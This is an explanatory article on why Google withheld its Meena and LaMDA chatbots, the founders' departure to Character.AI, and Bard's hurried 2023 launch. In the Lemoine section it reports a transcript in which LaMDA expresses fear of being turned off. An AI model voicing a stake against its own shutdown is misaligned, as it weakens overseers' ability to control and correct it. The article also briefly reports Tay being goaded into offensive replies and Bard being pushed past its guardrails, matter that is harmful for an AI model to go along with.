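# Google's refusal to release Meena and LaMDA, and the departure and return of Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas

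## Meena: the chatbot Google described but did not release in 2020

Meena was a chatbot that a team at Google developed in the late 2010s and described in a research paper in January 2020. Google did not release it to the public. Over the next two years, the company also held back LaMDA, a larger system developed from Meena. In late 2021, two of the researchers most closely associated with the work, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google did not release a public chatbot, Bard, until 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both men returned to Google under a deal made in August 2024.

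### De Freitas, Shazeer and language models

*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business, gives the fullest account of the project's early years. De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer, was working on YouTube when he started an AI side project around 2018. He wanted to build a chatbot that mimicked human conversation more closely than any earlier one. The computer scientist Ray Kurzweil, whom Google hired in 2013, had already worked on several chatbots there, including one named Danielle.

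Shazeer had joined Google in 2000 and made his name there by improving the search engine's spelling corrector. In 2017 he co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design that most later chatbots use. By his own account he had been hooked on language modelling since 2015, and in *Hot Chips Keynote* (Shazeer, 2025) he called it the "Best Problem Ever". A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

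Shazeer's slides illustrate why people expected so much from making these models bigger. In 2018, two Transformer models trained on Wikipedia each wrote an article on Abraham Lincoln without having seen the real one. The model with 33 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) described Lincoln as "an American voodoo activist and former alcoholic". The model with 5 billion parameters described him as a lawyer and politician who was president from March 1861 until his assassination in April 1865. This article was far better, and its mistakes were much harder to spot. It called Lincoln the 19th president, when he was the 16th, and gave his birthplace as Newark, New Jersey.

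### The AI Principles and Tay

De Freitas began his project at about the time Google adopted rules for AI development. In 2018 employees protested against Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract under which Google's AI would help to identify potential drone targets. Google dropped the contract and promised not to use its AI in weapons. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also announced seven AI Principles. Fox Business reported that they were meant to limit the spread of unfairly biased technology, and that under them AI tools should be accountable to people and "built and tested for safety". The principles were general and set no specific standard for chatbots, so Google had to judge how to apply them to Meena.

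Some Google employees already had in mind the failure of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users goaded it into offensive replies, including support for Adolf Hitler, and Microsoft had to withdraw it. Tay failed with users who were trying to make it fail, rather than in ordinary conversation.

### How Meena worked

Most chatbots of the time either handled a narrow task or combined hand-written rules with stored replies. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) examined whether a single neural network could converse on any subject if it was large enough and trained on enough conversation.

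Google trained Meena on public social-media conversations. A post and the replies beneath it form a tree, and the team treated any path down the tree as a conversation. Each message on the path became a response for the model to learn, with up to seven earlier messages as its context. The team removed messages that were very short or very long, contained a web address, came from an account with "bot" in its name, or were flagged as offensive by a commercial text classifier. It also removed all the replies beneath those messages. That left 867 million pairs of context and response, about 40 billion words. The model had 2.6 billion parameters and trained for 30 days on 2,048 cores of Google's own AI chips. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that the team compared it with, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about an eighth as much text.

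Meena drew 20 candidate replies at random from its own probabilities, then used the one to which it assigned the highest probability. This raised its score on the team's quality measure by about ten percentage points compared with drawing a single reply. A more conventional search for the most likely wording gave dull results. When asked why it liked the ocean, the model using that method mostly produced variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love it."

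In training, the network had one objective, low perplexity, which is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) describes perplexity as the number of options a model is choosing from. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a model that gives ten options equal probability at every step scores 10. The best version of Meena, with a vocabulary of about 8,000 word pieces, scored 10.2.

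### What SSA measured

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but the team also needed to know whether people found the replies any good, so it devised the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Paid raters judged whether each reply made sense in the conversation and, if it did, whether it was specific to that conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis" but would fit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer counts as specific. SSA is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

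The second question is needed because a chatbot can do well on the first with bland replies. To show this, Adiwardana and colleagues invented GenericBot, which replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a conversational model from Microsoft. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA is (70 + 0) / 2 = 35%. DialoGPT, with 39% of its replies specific, has an SSA of 51%.

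The team tested the chatbots in two ways. In the static test, each chatbot answered the same 1,477 conversation openings, which were one to three turns long, and five raters labelled every answer. In the interactive test, people chatted with the bot about whatever they liked for 14 to 28 turns and labelled its replies as they went. Each version of Meena had about 100 of these conversations. For a human benchmark, Google volunteers held 100 conversations with each other, and independent raters scored them.

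In the interactive test, the basic version of Meena scored 72% and the full version 79%. The human volunteers scored 86%; 97% of what they wrote made sense, but only 75% was specific. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two well-known chatbots already open to anyone on the web, scored 56% each. DialoGPT scored 48%, and XiaoIce, a Mandarin chatbot developed at Microsoft, scored 31%. The comparison is least fair to XiaoIce, because its makers built it to keep users coming back over the long term and Google's team tested it through shared accounts, which interfered with its memory.

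Google's researchers probably cared less about the scores themselves than about how closely they tracked perplexity. Across versions of Meena, SSA rose almost linearly as perplexity fell (R² = 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Engineers can lower perplexity with more data, more computing power and better network designs. If the relationship held, human-level small talk would mostly require further scaling, though the team warned that it might not hold.

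### What SSA left out

None of this measured safety. A cruel or bigoted reply could score full marks if it made sense and was specific. Raters were supposed to mark factually wrong replies as not sensible, so SSA did catch some errors. But they judged by common sense, and the static test had no purely factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah runs. A confident falsehood like the Newark one could easily be rated sensible.

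Press accounts of Meena often give the 79% without saying what produced the improvement over 72%. Two points came from a change in how the program sampled its words. The other five came from a rule that deleted candidate replies which repeated an earlier turn, a fault that had turned up in about a third of the basic version's conversations. (In one of them Meena announced over and over that it would love to go to Japan.)

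The full version also had a safety filter, a separate classifier that removed "potentially sensitive or toxic" candidates before anyone saw them. Adiwardana and colleagues described this filter in one sentence and did not report how often it stepped in or how much it missed. The 79% score therefore describes a chatbot after an unknown number of its worst replies had been removed. They also noted that they never gave testers any incentive to chat adversarially, as the users who started Tay's trouble had done. From the published evidence, nobody outside Google could tell whether Meena would have held up better than Tay, and the paper gives no sign that the team had settled the question internally.

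### The first refusal

Google announced Meena on its research blog on 28 January 2020. In the post, Adiwardana and Luong wrote that safety and bias were "a key focus area" and that, because of the difficulties there, Google was not offering an external demo for the time being. They added that Google was considering whether to share the model checkpoint (the trained network itself) and might do so "in the coming months" to help other researchers. VentureBeat's launch coverage presented the decision as a matter of timing, with no immediate demo and perhaps access for researchers later.

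An account that emerged three years later described a firmer refusal. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager whom Fox Business quoted by name, the team had wanted to release Meena, if only in a limited form, and Google's leadership rejected the proposal on the grounds that the chatbot did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness. Other outlets, including 9to5Google (2023), repeated the same report, so the account rests on his testimony alone. Nemade was well placed to give it because he worked on the chatbot until 2020 and co-wrote the Meena paper with ten others, but he also belonged to the team whose proposal was rejected.

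Google did not dispute Nemade's account. A spokesman said that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that Google had barred it from wider release over the years for "various reasons." The company added that there is a big gap between a research prototype and a product that is safe for everyday use. "Various reasons" is broader than safety and fairness, and current and former employees told the same reporters that executives also feared for Google's reputation and its search-advertising business. Neither Nemade nor the spokesman named a test that Meena had failed.

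Google's safety explanation is still believable for 2020. Google gave that explanation at the time, before it had a rival's product to make excuses about, and the paper contained little evidence on safety. But the safety concerns justified withholding a public demo more than they justified withholding all outside access. A few dozen outside researchers with access to Meena could have done the hostile testing that the team had not reported.

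### The comparison with GPT-2

The limited release that Meena's team had in mind followed OpenAI's example. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full model, saying that people could use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text on a massive scale. OpenAI released a small version first, then larger ones over the following months, and made the full model available for anyone to download that November, before Google described Meena.

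The team's argument depended on Meena and GPT-2 being more alike than they were. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user pasted in, and OpenAI said it was worried about people misusing it on purpose. Meena held conversations, so it was most likely to harm the person using it, and an offensive reply would have carried the name of a company that hundreds of millions of people relied on for facts. Google made a similar point when it said that it has to be more thoughtful than smaller start-ups about what it releases.

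But OpenAI's approach shows that there were options between a public demo and no release at all. Microsoft, which had good reason to be nervous after Tay, had found another option. It let anyone download the DialoGPT network but held back the script that turned the network's predictions into replies, so the Meena team had to write its own script to test DialoGPT.

### Shazeer's part in Meena

Later retellings tend to credit Meena to De Freitas and Shazeer as a pair, or to Shazeer alone. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, for instance, calls it the chatbot "he had developed". The Meena paper's first author is Daniel Adiwardana, who is almost certainly De Freitas under another surname, since by all accounts De Freitas started the project but no one of that name is on the author list. Shazeer is not an author, though the acknowledgements thank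 him twice, for comments on drafts and for help with the project. Meena also drew on his earlier work, using a variant of the Transformer and a training method that he had co-invented. According to Fox Business, he joined the team only later, around the time it renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Shazeer's own list of his projects since 2018 combines the two as "Meena/LaMDA", which may explain some of the confusion.

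Shazeer may still have been Meena's most ambitious advocate. *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) describes an internal memo titled "MEENA Eats The World", in which he predicted that language models would become part of people's lives in many ways and come to use most of the world's computing power. Patel and Nishball write that decision makers mostly ignored it or even laughed at it. They name no source, and in the same passage they claim that GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, was trained on more than 60 times as much text as Meena, when the true ratio was about five. Their account is therefore weak evidence of what the memo said, and weaker evidence of how its readers reacted. It is easier to believe that Shazeer had such high expectations in general, because the Fox Business article, citing people who heard him and De Freitas at the time, reports that both men expected chatbots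 like theirs to transform the way people searched the internet.

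## LaMDA: the further refusals and the departure of 2021

De Freitas's team kept working on the chatbot after Google declined to release Meena. In *Your AI Friends Have Awoken*, a 2023 interview on the No Priors podcast, Shazeer recalled that De Freitas had staffed the project with colleagues who were neglecting their day jobs, and had asked people for their allotted time on Google's AI chips. Shazeer helped him move the chatbot onto much larger language models, and it became an "internal viral sensation". The new system was called LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications.

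Shazeer thought that the biggest improvements would come from spending far more money on language models, and that the way to attract the money was to show an application that was clearly valuable to billions of people. He therefore wanted the public to use the chatbot, because one that only Google employees could talk to would not demonstrate that value.

### How LaMDA chose a reply

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes the system in detail. Shazeer was also a co-author, but the paper appeared in January 2022, after both men had left, and it presents a recipe for building such chatbots rather than a final version. Its figures may not apply to the versions that executives turned down in 2020 and 2021, which were probably less safe, since Google says it improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years.

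Google trained LaMDA to predict the next token in 1.56 trillion words of text, nearly 40 times as much as it had used for Meena. Half came from conversations on public forums, and the rest from Wikipedia, programming sites and other web pages. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and training it took slightly more computation than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

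Like Meena, LaMDA drafted several candidate replies, in its case 16, and then chose one. Meena had used the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability. For LaMDA, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, marked thousands of replies as sensible or not, specific or not, interesting or not, and safe or unsafe. The team then fine-tuned the network on these labels, training it further on this much smaller set of examples, so that it could predict how a crowdworker would mark a new reply.

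LaMDA used the predictions to discard every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the remaining candidates by

$$\text{score} = 3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

where each $P$ is the predicted probability that raters would give the reply that label. Suppose that a user mentions having had a headache all week, and that the safety threshold is 0.80. (All the numbers and replies in this example are invented, and the paper does not give the real threshold.)

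| Candidate reply | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's always dehydration. Skip the doctor and drink a gallon of water." | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 4.25 |
| "A whole week? Have you seen a doctor about it?" | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 3.90 |
| "Sorry to hear that." | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.14 |

The dehydration reply has the highest score, but LaMDA never ranks it because it fails the safety filter, so the user gets the question about the doctor instead. A high quality score cannot make up for a low safety prediction. But the filter works only if the prediction is accurate. If the network had put the dehydration reply's safety at 0.85, the user would have received bad medical advice.

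Further fine-tuning taught the network to check its drafts. Crowdworkers looked up the factual claims in LaMDA's replies and rewrote the replies to match what they found, and the network learned to imitate them. It could send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, read the results, then search again or answer the user. In one conversation, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA's draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is very unlikely, because Miró's career was nearly over when Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. Two searches found no support for the claim, and the final reply instead mentioned her background in Japanese flower arranging, with a link to the source.

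### The safety results

The Meena team had published no safety test, so the LaMDA paper was a big step forward. It set out rules, based on the AI Principles, on topics such as dangerous advice, slurs, stereotypes and harmful misinformation. People then held 8,000 conversations with the model. Some chatted normally, some raised sensitive topics and some tried to provoke it into breaking the rules. Crowdworkers judged about 14% of the model's roughly 48,000 replies unsafe.

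For the test, the team set aside 1,458 turns from the hostile conversations and had each version of the model respond to them. A response passed if, for every rule, at least two of three raters saw no violation. A separate test on 784 turns measured groundedness. Among replies that make claims about the world, groundedness is the share whose claims a known source supports.

| Model size (parameters) | Safety, before fine-tuning | Safety, after | Groundedness, before | Groundedness, after |
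|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 53.0% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% | 47.1% | 64.6% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% | 57.9% | 73.2% |

Making the model almost 70 times larger raised its safety score by only 3.2 points. Fine-tuning the smallest model raised its score by 9 points, putting it well ahead of the largest model without fine-tuning. Scaling was therefore not enough for safety, though the Meena results had suggested it might provide most of what a good chatbot needed. Thoppilan and colleagues explain that a network that learns only to predict its training text will also reproduce the unsafe parts of that text.

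A score of 95.2% still means about 70 bad responses to 1,458 provocations. The rate in ordinary conversation was presumably lower, but the paper doesn't report it. The team also asked crowdworkers to write their own safe and well-sourced replies to a sample of the same prompts, and concluded that its models were "still far from" their performance on both safety and groundedness. (The results table has no human safety score.)

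The groundedness result was arguably the more awkward one for a search company. More than a quarter of the replies that made factual claims included some that raters could not trace to a known source. In one published conversation, LaMDA twice rejected a user's suggestion that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, then said that he had brought back moon rocks. In a blog post about Google Research's *LaMDA* paper, the company called using search to check claims "very early work".

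Some of the fine-tuned model's replies were also poor in ways that average scores don't show. When a user said they felt depressed and asked what to do, the model without fine-tuning suggested a shower, a walk, a friend and finally a psychiatrist. The fine-tuned model recommended stand-up comedy on Netflix or YouTube and said the user would then "forget about it". The paper acknowledges that some of LaMDA's replies were still problematic.

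### Harms outside the test

"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" describes several limits of its safety testing. Most of the people trying to break the model found its common faults but missed the rare ones, which can be the most serious. All of the testers were in the United States. The single safety score also treated a mildly rude remark and a dangerous instruction as equal failures.

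Raters judged one reply at a time, in conversations of five to ten exchanges, so the test could not detect harm that builds up over weeks or months. The paper's example is a user becoming dependent on the chatbot. The paper also warns that people could use such a system to impersonate someone by copying their conversational style, and that users tend to attribute a personality to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine.

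### What De Freitas and Shazeer asked for

Fox Business describes three requests that the pair made, all on the word of people it does not name:

- They pushed Google to give outside researchers access, and executives refused. The report gives no date for this, so it may overlap with the limited release that the Meena team proposed.
- From 2020 they looked for ways to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, the voice helper on Google's phones and speakers. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer users' questions, but this did not lead to a launch while they were there. In May 2021 9to5Google noted that no Google product was using LaMDA.
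- Later they asked for a public demo, and executives turned that down too.

The same people said that on at least one of these occasions, executives told the pair that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Shazeer has since publicly confirmed the general account. "I was frustrated I couldn't launch at Google," he said in *Universally Accessible Intelligence with Character.ai's Noam Shazeer* (2023), the transcript of an interview with the venture capital firm a16z. He did not discuss the individual requests there, and he and De Freitas declined to be interviewed for the newspaper report.

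The Assistant request was the riskiest of the three. More than 500 million people used Assistant every month, so even one harmful reply per 10,000 users would have meant more than 50,000 a month.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru

While these discussions were going on, Google became involved in a public argument about language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, said in late 2020 that Google had fired her. By her account, she had refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and had complained about the matter in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said that the research was not rigorous enough. (The LaMDA paper later cited it.)

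Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reports that "after a prominent researcher left", the company revised its research review process and appointed HR specialists to look at certain sensitive departures. In May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group.

Gebru's dispute with Google was about a research paper, and neither side was arguing for LaMDA's release. But the dispute would have made any failure by a Google chatbot more embarrassing, because critics could have said the company had pushed out the person who warned about it.

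### The May 2021 demonstration and the departure

A week after the promise about the ethics group, Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference. He played two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. According to The Next Web (2021), Pluto complained of being under-appreciated and the aeroplane called its questioner "my good friend". People briefed on the matter told Fox Business that researchers had prepared the conversations only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai.

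In *LaMDA*, the announcement on its blog, Google said that its "highest priority" with such technologies was to minimise risks such as bias, hateful speech and misleading information. The recordings fitted this policy because the public could not provoke LaMDA into producing such output, but they also gave outsiders no way to judge how it behaved when someone tried.

De Freitas and Shazeer began preparing to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it, according to Fox Business's unnamed sources. MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing Deal* dates Shazeer's departure to October 2021. The two men incorporated their company, Character Technologies, that November.

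They gave their reasons a year later in a Washington Post interview, which appeared in The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*. They said that they had left to get the technology into as many hands as possible. (The photo caption names De Freitas as Daniel de Freitas Adiwardana, which confirms that he was the Meena paper's first author.)

### Blake Lemoine and the AI Test Kitchen

Google came closer to a release after Shazeer and De Freitas had left. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had been testing LaMDA for safety, told Fox Business that the company considered launching a version at its conference in May 2022. He said it dropped the plan when his conclusions about LaMDA began to cause controversy inside Google.

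Lemoine had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, and compared it to "a 7-year-old, 8-year-old kid that happens to know physics" (Fortune, 2023). In one of the transcripts he used as evidence, the chatbot calls itself a person and expresses a fear of being turned off, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a DeepLearning.AI article. In early June 2022 Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. He had hired a lawyer to argue that LaMDA had a right to exist, and had talked to someone on the House Judiciary Committee. Google fired him later that year and said there was no evidence of sentience "and lots of evidence against it".

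The transcripts were weak evidence for his claim. Thoppilan and colleagues had got LaMDA to speak as Mount Everest by starting the conversation with one line in which it introduced itself as the mountain. Raters found 91% of its replies consistent with that role. Since LaMDA took on the role so easily, it might also describe itself as a person without being one.

Lemoine's account of the cancelled launch is harder to assess. He gave it under his own name, but he was in a bitter dispute with Google and he is central to the story. Google announced a small release at the same conference, an app called AI Test Kitchen. Lemoine may have been describing a plan for something larger, and the app may be what remained of that plan.

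AI Test Kitchen let people try LaMDA under tight restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reports that the app opened on 25 August 2022 to small groups of US users, who had to request access. Google (2022) described three demos when it brought the app to New Zealand that October. Users could name a place and explore it in imagination, have LaMDA break a goal into smaller tasks, or chat with it only about dogs. They could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

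Before the launch, Google had hired experts to attack the system, and they found harmful outputs that earlier testing had missed. For instance, LaMDA sometimes failed to tell a harmless prompt from a hostile one, and it could stereotype people by gender or cultural background. Google added filters and wrote that these had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. So by late 2022 Google was willing to let outsiders use a chatbot with known faults, as long as it could limit who used it and what they talked about.

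### Why Google refused

Google's official reason was its AI Principles, which did influence its decisions in at least one similar case. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes a review of Imagen, a program that makes images from written descriptions. Google at first stopped Imagen from producing pictures of people even in internal tests, and later decided against a public release, partly because the model reproduced stereotypes about skin colour and gender. Commercial self-interest is a less likely explanation for those decisions, because an image generator threatened Google's search business much less than a chatbot did.

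It is less clear how consistently Google applied the principles. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Lemoine said the company was "heading in the right direction" on AI ethics, but he thought the teams that sought out ethics reviews, such as YouTube's, were exceptions.

Unnamed employees told Fox Business that Google feared for its reputation and search advertising, which is also plausible. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2022, and a chatbot that invented facts under Google's name could have damaged the trust that business depended on. But no published document or on-the-record account from an executive shows that concern about advertising decided any particular refusal.

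The same report lists the disputes over Gebru and Lemoine among the things that made executives cautious. But Gebru left Google almost a year after it had refused to release Meena, so her case can only have affected later decisions. The Lemoine affair became public in June 2022, and Shazeer told No Priors that he and De Freitas had left before it, so it cannot have been the reason for any refusal that drove them out.

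Shazeer's own explanation was commercial. Asked on the podcast in April 2023 why Google had not released LaMDA, he said that large companies worry about launching products "that can say anything", and that the decision came down to how much a company risks against how much it stands to gain. That September, in the a16z interview *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), he said more bluntly that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He introduced the podcast answer with "I would guess", so he was not repeating a reason that executives had given him. He was also running a competitor by then, Character.AI, in which a16z and one of the podcast's hosts had invested.

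Google's reply that a prototype is not yet a safe product fits the published results well. It also conflicts with Shazeer's account less than it seems to, because the first of Google's AI Principles also calls for weighing risks against benefits. The principle asks that a system's likely benefits to society substantially exceed its foreseeable risks, whereas Shazeer was talking about benefits and risks to the company. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice would have been bad for both, so it is hard to tell from the outside which concern mattered more to Google.

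Neither explanation accounts very well for Google's refusal to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, since that access would have put few users and little of Google's reputation at risk. When Google brought AI Test Kitchen to New Zealand in October 2022, it wrote that external feedback was "the next, most helpful step to improve LaMDA". De Freitas and Shazeer had asked for outside access at least a year earlier.

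## Bard: Google's release after ChatGPT, and how the refusals were judged

In early November 2022, Google was still defending its caution. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that Google did not want people to be able to produce material in bulk "without any controls", at least not yet. He did not think it "would be responsible for us to be the people driving that". Four weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT free to anyone with an internet connection (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

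### The "code red"

ChatGPT threatened Google's digital advertising business, which brought in more than 80% of its revenue, because people who get a full answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. In December 2022 management declared a "code red", according to the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz. Google reassigned staff from several departments, including Trust and Safety, to help develop and release new AI products before its annual conference in May. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, came back for meetings on AI strategy.

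An internal slide presentation is probably the best evidence of how Google's attitude to risk changed, because it dates from the time and doesn't rely on memory. A New York Times article from January 2023, reprinted in Khaleej Times, describes plans for more than 20 new products that year and a version of the search engine with chatbot features. Through a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", Google pushed the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve it sooner. The company would also find ways for product teams to conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

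The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the primary risks. They did not list fairness, one of the two reasons Google's leadership had reportedly rejected Meena. Google still prioritized accuracy and safety for the chatbot search demonstration. For other products it set a lower bar, aiming to reduce problems such as hate and misinformation rather than prevent them. By its own analysis, Google's tools were also worse at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content than OpenAI reported its own tools to be.

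### The announcement and the telescope error

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Pichai (2023) wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Bard would run on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA. This version was much smaller than the full model and needed far less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. A group of "trusted testers" would try Bard first, and the public would get access within weeks.

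Using a smaller model may have made Bard less accurate. In the LaMDA paper's tests, a much smaller fine-tuned model came close to the largest one on safety but did clearly worse on groundedness. Those tests are only a rough guide to Bard, because Google did not give its size in the announcement and had a year to improve the system.

Bard made its first public mistake in a promotional video. Asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope someone could tell a nine-year-old about, it answered, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken those in 2004. Reuters spotted the error shortly before a Google event in Paris on 8 February, and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that day. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in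 ad*, Coulter and Bensinger also blame the event itself, at which Google did not say when its search engine would get the new features.

A Google spokesperson said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was "kicking off this week" with its outside testers. Google had evidently published the video before that testing had got very far. Google also told reporters, in an article republished by Fox Business, that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that there was so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. In 2020 Google had given unresolved safety problems as its reason for not offering a demo of Meena.

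### The overruled risk evaluation

Google employees tried Bard before the public did. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, describes their reactions. One called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said that anyone who followed its instructions for landing a plane would often have crashed. In February an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

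In December, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles, had told the group that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored its products for readiness in several categories, and they still needed 100% for child safety. For fairness, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, instead of 99%. The report doesn't include how Google calculated these scores, so the size of this concession is hard to judge.

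In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that judged Bard potentially harmful and unready for release. Gennai overruled them, according to people who knew of the decision. She replied that the decision wasn't solely hers. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She did not dispute that the reviewers thought Bard unready.

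Bard opened on 21 March 2023 to people in the United States and Britain who signed up for it. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) called it an "early experiment" and showed one of its errors, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant. Google limited the number of exchanges in a conversation and included a "Google it" button to help users check Bard's answers.

### Whether Bard was safer

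Bard was probably safer than the chatbot that De Freitas and Shazeer had wanted to release. Google had worked on LaMDA for years, hired experts to attack it before the AI Test Kitchen launch, and added warnings and a limit on conversation length for Bard. Some employees told Bloomberg that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google could also argue that it had kept to Ghahramani's position, since he had objected to a release without any controls.

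Neither of Google's launch posts gives a safety score for Bard. In April 2023, Prakash (2023) reported in *With the right prompts Google’s Bard can easily jump its guardrails* that a research group had got Bard to produce misinformation on eight out of ten topics. The same month, Pichai said in a television interview quoted by Murray (2023) that nobody in the field had solved hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up.

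The evidence that Google became more willing to take risks is much more direct. The slides announced such a change, Gennai discussed a lower threshold for fairness, and Google cited public excitement as a reason to go ahead. Google also announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, which left little time for a large improvement in safety. The change in risk tolerance therefore probably explains most of the timing.

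Google still had good reasons to release Bard and accept more risk than in 2021. Millions of people were already using a chatbot that made things up, so holding Bard back would no longer have kept the technology from the public. Users had also begun to learn what kinds of mistakes to expect. But Bard's scuba-diving advice was no less dangerous for these reasons, and one employee thought it "would likely result in serious injury or death".

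### The lost lead

Many people concluded that Google had wasted an advantage. It had described a working chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on putting the technology into its search product. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers could find it so hard to get access to its best models that they often tried out ideas on other companies' models first.

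It is less certain that an earlier release would have brought Google the success OpenAI had. The novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing assistant derived from LaMDA and found it of little use. He said such systems raised his expectations and then disappointed him "in a thousand little ways". If Google had released LaMDA to the public in 2021, it might have attracted hundreds of millions of users, or it might have drawn mostly press coverage of its worst replies.

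Google had lost its lead in chatbots by 2025, but it still dominated search, and the feared damage to its search engine had not happened. In a September 2025 opinion, according to MLex, Judge Amit Mehta found that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines. He also found that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, may have strengthened the company's position, with US queries up by 1.5 to 2%.

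### Bing and the case for caution

Fox Business suggested in March 2023 that Google's approach "could prove to be prudent", because of Microsoft's experience with its new Bing chatbot. In February, users had reported inaccurate answers and disturbing conversations, including some aggressive or unhinged replies. Microsoft called the product a work in progress and limited the length of chats.

Bing's trouble supports Google's caution in one respect, because Google's researchers had tested LaMDA in conversations of only five to ten exchanges and could easily have missed faults that emerge in longer ones. Bard limited the number of exchanges when it opened a month later, and Google may have learned to do this from Microsoft's trouble without going through the same trouble itself.

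Google also had more to lose from a badly behaved chatbot, as Fortune (2023) noted when Bard opened. The previews of Bard and the new Bing both contained factual errors, but Microsoft's shares rose about 3% on the day Alphabet's fell.

However, Microsoft kept the Bing chatbot running and restricted it when problems appeared. The problems in Bing's first weeks are a good reason not to launch a chatbot without restrictions, but a weak reason to refuse the limited access that De Freitas and Shazeer had requested.

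### The antitrust trial

The claim that Google was protecting its search business reached a US federal court in 2023. The Justice Department accused Google of illegally dominating online search by paying to be the default search engine on web browsers and smartphones, which cost it $26 billion in 2021. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that the two sides broadly agreed that Google had held its technology back but disagreed about why.

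The government argued that Google had been far ahead in generative AI and had withheld it for fear of losing its monopoly. As evidence, it pointed to how fast Google released AI products once Microsoft began competing. The argument helped the government because it had to show harm to consumers, and deliberately delaying a technology would count as harm.

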